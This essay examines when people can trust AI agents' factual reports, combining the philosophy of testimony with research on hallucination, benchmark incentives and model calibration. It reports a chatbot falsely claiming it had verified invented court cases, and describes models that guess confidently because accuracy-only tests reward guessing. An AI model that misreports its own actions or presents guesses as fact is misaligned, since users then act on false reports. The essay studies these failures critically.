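# Trusting AI systems to remember and report facts, compared with trusting human experts

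## What it means to take someone's word, and what an AI agent is

In philosophy, testimony means learning things from what others say. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places came that way, and philosophers have argued since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, about when people are right to believe what they are told. In the 2020s, people have also begun to learn things from AI agents. An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Such agents look things up, keep notes on what they find and write reports that people act on. People have old rules of thumb for deciding which human experts to believe, and it is not obvious which of those rules still work for AI agents.

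Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI agent to vet a possible supplier. The agent reports that the supplier was founded in 1987 and that its accounts for last year show a loss. The agent also reports that it has checked the company register, the official list on which firms must appear.

The three statements each take up one line and have the same confident tone, but they have different origins. The agent had no document in front of it when it wrote 1987. The date came from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and it could be a plausible guess or the founding year of another firm with a similar name. For the loss, the agent read the accounts, made a note and later wrote the report from the note, so any error could have arisen at any of those steps. The statement about the register describes what the agent did, so it can be false even if the supplier is properly registered.

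### Why nearly everyone depends on being told

"Testimony" here means telling someone that something is so, in a way that invites them to believe it on the teller's word. The computer scientist Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives everyday examples: people say they know their birthday because their parents told them, and the way to the restaurant because a man on the corner told them. Whether a machine can testify in the full sense is a separate dispute, but its output at least reaches the reader in the same form as testimony.

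In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig examined how deeply people depend on others for what they believe. He began by listing things he believed without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburetor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence, much of it is accessible only to people with long training, and life is short.

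In Hardwig's analysis, person A has evidence for a proposition, *p*. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. He held that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even though B's reasons are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry the question needs, not evidence for *p* itself. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and a chain of people citing one another proves nothing unless someone at the end of it has examined the evidence.

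The statement "I have checked the register" is therefore more important than it looks. It is a claim about inquiry, and the manager needs to know whether the agent checked before she can take its word on the supplier's legal standing. But she has only the agent's word that it did. The 1987 date poses another problem for the formula. Presumably somebody once looked the date up and wrote it down, and the text ended up in the training data, but neither the manager nor the agent can trace it back to that person.

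Hardwig argued that a layman should usually defer to experts when he cannot do the inquiry, judge the evidence or even understand it, because someone who insists on thinking for himself about everything ends up with cruder and less tested beliefs. The layman may raise objections, but the experts are the ones able to judge them. He can, however, reasonably refuse to defer if he suspects that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments directly.

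Experts, like laymen, rely on other people's word for most of their working lives. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 "charm events" (short-lived particles of a certain type). Improving the accelerator and making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided up the analysis, and the group that handled about a third of it spent about 60 person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper. In 1985, Hardwig left open whether people can know such a result "vicariously", without holding the evidence for it, or whether only the community knows it and no single member does. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he chose vicarious knowledge, which makes trust as basic to science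 as evidence is. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) tries to explain how believing on trust could ground knowledge in cases like these.

### Competence, sincerity and trust

On the usual account, others can properly believe a speaker only if she is competent, meaning she knows what she is talking about, and sincere, meaning she says what she believes. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions coming from Vermont. The listener assumes, without thinking about it, that the student knows where home is and is not making it up. If a human clerk had vetted the supplier, the two conditions would make the possible failures fairly easy to classify. A wrong founding year or a misread balance sheet would be a failure of competence. A false claim to have checked the register would probably be a lie, since people seldom misremember whether they did a job that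 morning.

The sorting is harder with an AI agent. Magnus argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense and so can be neither sincere nor insincere, because sincerity needs a possible gap between what one believes and what one says. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, leaves open whether such systems can hold justified beliefs. It defines them by what they do: they pursue goals related to knowledge without sustained human input, and they change what information is available to everyone else. A manager can work with this definition, but she still has to know whether the line about the register is true, whatever the fault is called if it isn't.

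Trust is more than reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will, and it differs from mere reliance because it can end in betrayal, "or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that others who cite her tend to drop the second half of that phrase. It is worth keeping because most failures of informants are less dramatic than betrayal.

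Good will is the weak part of the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections: people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The idea that survives these objections is that when we trust someone, we treat them as answerable, so that if they fail, they have let us down. Relying on a person or a thing, such as an alarm clock, requires only the expectation that it will perform as it has before.

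Relying on a source is often enough for believing it. Magnus believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and plans accordingly, without considering the website's motives. The manager could treat the agent's report in the same way if the agent had proved reliable. But the website reports on the same narrow question each time, whereas vetting a supplier involves choices about where to look and when to stop. Baier observed that giving someone this kind of discretion is a large part of trusting them. Her example of its abuse is a babysitter who decides, with the best of intentions, to paint the nursery purple. Watching every step can reduce this risk, but it also means trusting less.

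### Whether belief needs a reason first

The manager may know nothing about the agent's record. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer in her position may believe a human speaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out both positions. Reductionists, who go back to Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that she must have no unresolved grounds for doubt. Non-reductionists, who go back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that the absence of such grounds is enough, because she has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her. Few dispute that testimony can give knowledge. Hume himself wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life", as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*.

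Critics of the presumptive right say it licenses gullibility. In one thought experiment, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this but no reason to believe it either, and believing it seems foolish. Critics of reductionism point out that three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they could check their parents' record, and that a traveller in a strange country seems entitled to believe a passer-by who gives directions to the hotel. Reductionism also risks circularity, because confirming that Alice tells the truth may require Bill's word, and then someone has to vouch for Bill.

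Some reductionists avoid the circle by requiring only that the hearer have reasons to believe this speaker, on this sort of subject, on this occasion. She can often get those reasons by checking for herself, for example by asking to see the new puppy a friend claims to have. Hybrid views require the hearer to have enough reason for her belief not to be irrational, and the speaker to be reliable in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among the non-reductionists, which is a little surprising because his formula demands good reasons. This is probably because he lets those reasons come from other people, as when he checks a cardiologist by asking other physicians.

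For an AI agent, the narrow demand looks like the better starting point. Reid's argument for believing by default was about human beings, who naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to have some sense of when not to. It would take a further argument to extend it to a language model. The traveller also has a lifetime of experience with passers-by, while the manager may have had this version of the agent for only a month.

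### Reliability and calibration

She would like to measure reliability, the share of a source's statements on a given kind of question that are true. The kind of question matters because an accountant can be nearly always right about tax and hopeless about football. Magnus doubts that a single percentage would mean anything for chatbots, because the rate differs from one chatbot to another, can change between conversations when engineers adjust a system, and depends on the topic and even the wording of the question. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its makers may have patched only that answer. He therefore sets the statistics aside, but another response could be to state the model, date and topic with every figure.

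Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches the share of its statements that are true, at each level of confidence. If a well-calibrated source says it is "90% sure" of each of 200 statements, about 180 of them will be true.

A source can be reliable or well calibrated without being both. For example, one agent might make 100 statements, present them all as certain and get 90 right. Another might get only 70 right, but mark 50 statements as 96% sure, of which 48 are true, and the other 50 as 44% sure, of which 22 are true. The first agent is more reliable, but the second is better calibrated. A manager with limited time would know which half of the second agent's report to check, while the first agent's ten errors could be anywhere.

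### The parts of an AI agent

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. To write an answer, it adds one of the likely pieces to the text, predicts again from the longer text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time so that its predictions come closer to what the writers actually wrote. Further training, some of it with human feedback, makes the model answer questions and follow instructions rather than just continue text.

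During training, the weights absorb a great deal of information about the world, which a question can later draw out, as Marchal and colleagues note. If the model outputs 1987 as the year the supplier was founded, it does so because 1987 is a likely continuation of a sentence about the firm's founding. The weights contain no file on the supplier that anyone could open.

The context is everything the model can read while it answers: the instructions, any documents, and the steps so far. Its size is limited. In ordinary use, the model's weights don't change while it works, so whatever it learns about the supplier today exists only in the context and is lost when the context is cleared, unless it has been saved elsewhere.

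Three additions turn a language model into an agent. The first is a set of tools, such as a web search, a document reader or a connection to the company register. The model cannot operate a tool directly, so it writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and puts the result into the context, and the model continues from there. After a few hundred repetitions, the program has done something that resembles a day's work. The second addition is external memory. A long job outgrows the context, so the agent writes notes or summaries to a file and reads them back when it needs them. The third is a log, in which the surrounding software can record each request and its result.

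An agent's notes and its log are both records of its work, but the model writes the notes, as it writes the final report, and does not write the log. So a manager who wants to know whether the agent consulted the register would look in the log, because the notes and the final report are both the agent's testimony.

In 2023 two lawyers in the United States had to pay a fine for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it answered that it had checked again and found them in legal databases. Magnus points out that it had not consulted the databases and could not have done so. If an agent has a working connection to the register, its claim to have checked may well be true. But a false claim is then harder to spot, because the reader can't dismiss it as impossible.

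We can ask how often reports like the one on the supplier are true, and what entitles a listener to believe them. The first question calls for measurement, and the answer may differ for a recalled date, a figure from a document and a claim about the agent's own actions. The second is a separate question, because an agent could be right nearly every time while the manager has no grounds for thinking so, and she could have excellent grounds for believing it on the one day it is wrong.

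## How a language model recalls facts, and why it guesses

The supplier's founding year, 1987, came from the model's weights. Researchers have a fair understanding of how training stores a date there and how the model retrieves it when asked. They also have a mathematical argument for why a model that never learned the date will tend to give one anyway.

### How a fact gets into the weights and out again

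Suppose the training text included the sentence "Harlow Valves, founded in 1987, supplies the brewing trade." At "founded in", training would adjust the model's weights to make "1987" slightly more probable after similar words. Training on every other fact adjusts the same weights. A sentence that occurs once therefore has only a small effect, which later training can weaken. The effect is stronger when hundreds of pages repeat a fact in different words.

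Much of the work on how models retrieve such facts began with older, smaller models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already dated by then. Such a model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer has a part called attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part that works on each position separately. The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocked attention between chosen positions, and checked which blocks stopped the models from giving the right answer (Apple).

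They concluded that recall happens in stages. In the early layers, the model adds many associated attributes to its numbers for the subject, Beats Music. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the end of the sentence. In later layers, attention picks out the subject's attribute that fits the relation. If two firms have similar names, the attributes the model adds for each may overlap, which is one way a model could attach the wrong firm's founding year to the supplier.

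In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a longer chain of recall in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. So a model can assemble a fact from several stored associations as it answers, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

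The model doesn't look up a source at any of these stages. Training uses a company filing and a forum post in the same way, as text to predict, and both change the same weights. The update doesn't record which document caused the change. A model can still write "according to the company register, the firm dates from 1987", because founding dates often appear in such sentences. But the attribution is also recalled text, and the model may have learned the date somewhere else.

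Models also sometimes use what they learned in training instead of what the prompt contains. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024), a review of hallucination in medical systems, lists this as one cause of error. For example, an agent that has just opened a page with the correct founding year could still write a wrong one it recalls from training.

### A birthday for everyone

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources. For the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as the preprint places his birthday in autumn without giving the exact date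 (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025).

After "his birthday is", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If it has learned the date, most of the probability falls on one day. If it hasn't, the probability spreads over many days and the software picks one of them, which is why the answers change. The sentence looks equally definite in both cases. The model could in principle continue with "I don't know", but people who write sentences about birthdays usually know the date, so a program that imitates their sentences will rarely produce that continuation.

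*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) presents the full argument in two parts. The first shows that some false statements result from doing well at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The second is about the tests developers use afterwards, which reward guessing.

### Writing true sentences is harder than recognising them

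The pretraining argument starts with labeling texts as valid or false, a task that looks easier than writing them. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is-it-valid" problem. Every plausible text on a subject counts as either valid or false. Half the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they would occur in the training data, and half are false texts picked at random.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Their rule is to label a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of false texts. They then prove that the model's rate of false output when it writes freely has a floor:

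error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of false texts) − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. False texts make up half the test and are all equally likely to appear, so each one appears with a probability of half the threshold. The rule wrongly passes a false text when the model's probability of writing it is above the threshold, which is more than twice the text's probability of appearing in the test.

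The rule can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too low a probability. Valid texts make up half the test, so if these rejections account for 30% of all items, the model gives a low probability to 60% of the text in the training distribution. A model whose output resembles its training data will also produce such low-probability text about 60% of the time. Most of that output must be false, because there are few valid texts and those with a low probability can together account for only a little of it.

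The two subtractions correct for gaps in this reasoning. One is the ratio of valid to false texts, which allows for the small amount of improbable text that happens to be true. For a birthday, there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. For a true-or-false question, with one valid answer and one false one, the ratio is 1 and the formula gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

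The other correction, δ (delta), is the difference between the share of training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like requiring only that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the proportion of rainy days. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to text above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

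The simplest case is a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. This example assumes that whoever writes about this person always gives a date. A model with no information can do no better than give each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half the test. Doubling that error rate gives 100%. The bound subtracts half a percentage point for the ratio and nothing for δ, which is zero because neither the data nor the model has anything above the threshold. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

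### What facts seen only once can tell us

Some people appear in training data constantly and others hardly at all. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training data is an estimate of the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

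This claim rests on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose we collect a large number of statements about birthdays and find that a fifth of them concern people who come up only once. Then about a fifth of the next statements we collect will probably concern people who haven't come up at all. The model has no information about those people, so it will be wrong about nearly all of them. The facts seen once are used here to estimate how many facts are missing, and the claim doesn't imply that models forget whatever they have seen only once.

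The 20% figure is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts a further term for luck in sampling, which shrinks as the training data grows. With δ at zero and 100 million birthday statements, the guaranteed minimum falls from 20% to about 18%. With one million statements, it is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a calibrated method exists whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once. So in this setting, 20% is roughly the lowest error rate that calibrated prediction can achieve. They add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between the error rate and the share of facts seen once.

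Consistent with the theory, models seldom get a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeats every capital many times. An ordinary person's dates may appear only in an obituary. A small supplier's founding year is probably also rare, since it might appear only on the firm's website and in one or two directories. A well-known manufacturer's founding year appears more often. Before she knows anything else about the model, the manager could roughly judge how reliable an answer is by considering how many people have had reason to write the fact down.

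Published references don't fit the guide well. Authors, libraries and journals mention the same publications repeatedly, so few references should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references, including those used by the two lawyers fined in 2023. Kalai and colleagues reply that rare facts are only one cause of error. A model can also be badly suited to a type of fact, and a neural network stores titles less reliably than an ordinary database would.

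Letter-counting shows such a mismatch more clearly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word in chunks of several letters rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. False statements in the training data cause further errors, which the theorem does not cover.

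### What the bound leaves open

The theorem assumes error-free training data, a finite set of plausible texts, and user questions that come from the same distribution as the training examples. The birthday result also assumes that facts are random and independent of one another, and that each can be written in only one way. These are large simplifications, but most of them make the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contains falsehoods or when the questions are unlike anything in it.

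Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not remove the theorem's lower bound, because the theorem already allows for such examples. A well-calibrated predictor learns to write "I don't know" as often as the writers did, on the subjects where they did. That pattern reflects what the writers didn't know, which is no guide to what the model doesn't know.

The restriction to calibrated models matters much more, because it means the bound does not show that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint gives the example of a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates human text badly, so its δ is large and the bound does not imply a minimum error rate. The same happens in the birthday example if the model always answers "I don't know". Its output no longer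 resembles the training data at all, so δ rises to 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero.

Commercial models are trained further after pretraining, which can make them less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce 2023 charts for GPT-4 in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its results well and the further-trained model's match them less well. Calibration here refers to the probabilities that a model gives to texts, so losing it doesn't necessarily make the model's stated confidence less reliable. An agent that abstains whenever it is unsure could have a large δ and still be right 90% of the time when it tells the manager that it is 90% sure.

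*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reaches the same practical conclusion by a different route. It accepts that eliminating hallucinations entirely is impossible in theory, but denies that this determines how often errors must occur in practice. If developers can train models to abstain, we need another explanation for why the models still guess.

### Why the tests reward a guess

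Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess by comparing them to students taking an exam. If the exam awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student never gains by leaving a blank. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score. The proof takes a few lines and needs no assumption about how much the test-taker knows.

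Most well-known tests of language models work like this exam. Of ten influential ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4. An answer of "I don't know" could easily get the lower score.

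A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got fewer right, 16.0%, but it got only 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Among the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini was right about 43% of the time and o4-mini about 21%. When researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped declining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

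When wrong answers are penalized, guessing can score worse than abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Someone who is 60% sure and faces a penalty of 3 can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6 points, from answering. Such penalties are old, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". They want this done in mainstream tests because developers give less attention to special hallucination tests.

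### The experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026, they tested whether a method that reduces hallucination would look like an improvement under each way of scoring. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this method, a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't.

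Each cell below gives the average score per question before and after adding this consistency check. In the two "unstated" columns, the models saw only the question.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
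| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, in the first column of scores, the check makes every model look worse, even though it cuts the number of false answers. A developer who watched only that column would reject it. Once the question states the rule, the check helps every model at every penalty. (Where the rule was "no penalty", abstaining would have been pointless, so the check picked the better of the two answers.)

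We can also estimate from the table how the models behaved when nobody mentioned scoring. GPT-5 got 49% right, and a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer lowered its score to 5%, so it must have got about 44% wrong and declined to answer only about 7%. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 30% wrong and declined about a third. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so it had been declining some questions it could have answered correctly.

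The results at higher stakes are more worrying. For penalties of 3 and 9, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Asking an agent to leave out anything it is less than 90% sure of should therefore help, but the manager can't assume that what remains is 90% reliable.

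Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise the models' costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one particular fix, but it does not show that such scores cause models to guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them, which the researchers did not do. They rely instead on the reasonable observation that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame for guessing on tests that the whole industry shares.

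### How the strongest models do now

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

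When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis (2025) also found that more accurate models did not necessarily guess less. Grok 4 had the most right answers, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 28%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

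Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, so newer scores can't be compared with earlier ones. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The models do almost equally well on the published and private questions, which suggests that they have not simply memorised the published ones.

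Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Press accounts often misreport it as the share of all answers that are false.

Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got 68% of the questions right and had an overall score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong (68 − 22 = 46). The remaining 10% were partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, which is 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. A journalist could report that the model "hallucinates 69% of the time", although it gave false answers to only about 22 of every 100 questions. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

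A low hallucination rate can make a model look more useful than it is. A model that answered two questions out of 100 correctly and refused the other 98 would have a hallucination rate of 0% but be almost useless. The rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly, and left most of the rest unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right but also guessed much more. Which model serves the manager better depends on how much harm a false founding year would do her. On these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

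More general scores have also begun to penalise wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's Intelligence Index as a weighted average of a model's results across four categories of test. In version 4.0 of the index, the company dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues want the scores that developers watch most closely to stop rewarding guesses, and this change goes some way towards that.

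## Whether a model can tell what it knows

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it can abstain more often, but it will withhold correct answers as readily as wrong ones. The manager would like to know whether the agent that wrote "1987" could have warned her that it was guessing.

A self-audit is a source's check of whether it knows what it is about to say and where that knowledge came from. It draws on the abilities to sense whether an answer is likely to be right, to identify where the information came from, and to report either of these truthfully. One of these abilities can work while another fails. For example, a model's internal activity might mark a supplier's name as unfamiliar, but the model might give a date for that supplier anyway. It might also correctly judge that 1987 is likely to be right but wrongly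 say that the date came from the company register.

### The argument that nothing inside does the checking

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. They describe text generation as a walk across a vast graph whose points are pieces of text, with the model's probabilities determining the path. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and nothing in the procedure separates them. On this view, hallucination is how the system normally works, and the model produces a true sentence when likely text happens to match the facts.

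They argue that people have a further layer that detects conflicts and errors, estimates confidence and can suspend judgment. Even young children can say that they don't know. A language model, they say, has "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". When it writes "I'm not sure", it is producing another likely continuation of the text, without any internal signal of confidence.

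The account of the writing procedure is accurate, but it covers only the last step and leaves out how the network computes the probabilities. Before a date appears, dozens of layers have processed the supplier's name, and they could also have computed whether the name is familiar. If so, "I'm not sure" would become more probable when the model was likely to be wrong, and the words would be informative even though the software picked them in the usual way.

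The SimpleQA results suggest that a model can, to some extent, tell what it knows. GPT-5-mini was right about twice as often on the questions it chose to answer as on the whole set when it had to guess. If it had declined questions at random, the two rates would have been about the same. By subtraction, it could have correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it declined. This is far from proof of self-knowledge, since the model may simply have declined questions that sounded obscure.

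Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AI answers do harm even when they are accurate and well calibrated, because readers receive a finished answer with no visible trail of evidence and stop judging for themselves. This part of their argument is about readers, so it doesn't depend on what researchers find inside the models. Marchal and colleagues point to reliabilism, the view that a model's outputs can be justified if the process behind them reliably tracks the truth, whether or not the model understands anything. A self-audit can be judged the same way, by how well its signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

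### Scoring a source's confidence

Suppose a model marks 100 of its answers "90% sure" and 70 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. To score a model across all confidence levels, researchers sort its answers by confidence, divide them into groups (often ten of equal size), and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

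This single number can hide a large error in one group. If the group at 90% has a gap of 20 points and the other nine have gaps of 5, the expected calibration error is only 6.5 points. But the manager is most likely to act on the answers marked 90% without checking them, and those have the largest error.

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user find its errors. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and marks every one "70% sure", its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 50%, and perfect discrimination would give 100%.

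Much of the research on whether models can tell what they know goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They tested models, now outdated, with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched well with how often each option was correct. Calibration improved with size, and it worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

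For questions without multiple-choice options, researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. This measure separated right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming, although models tended to overrate their own answers. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them.

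Researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, their chance of getting it right. If a model answers correctly in six of ten attempts, the target is 60%. A model trained on trivia could to some extent tell which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but the percentages it gave for them were inaccurate. Its estimate rose when the prompt included a relevant document, even though it had been trained only on questions without documents.

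A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the difference was small, so most of what looked like self-knowledge may have been knowledge of difficulty. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI needs an explicit memory modelled on the brain's hippocampus, interprets the results sceptically, as narrow prediction that works only on the kind of question a model has practised. The poor percentages on new tasks support that interpretation, though the partial success at sorting those same tasks counts against its strongest version.

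### A signal for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a possible internal signal of whether a model knows about something. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for the signal using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

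Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of name. For example, the feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men*, while the feature for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

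The researchers changed these features to find out whether the model used them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it refused almost every question, even about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

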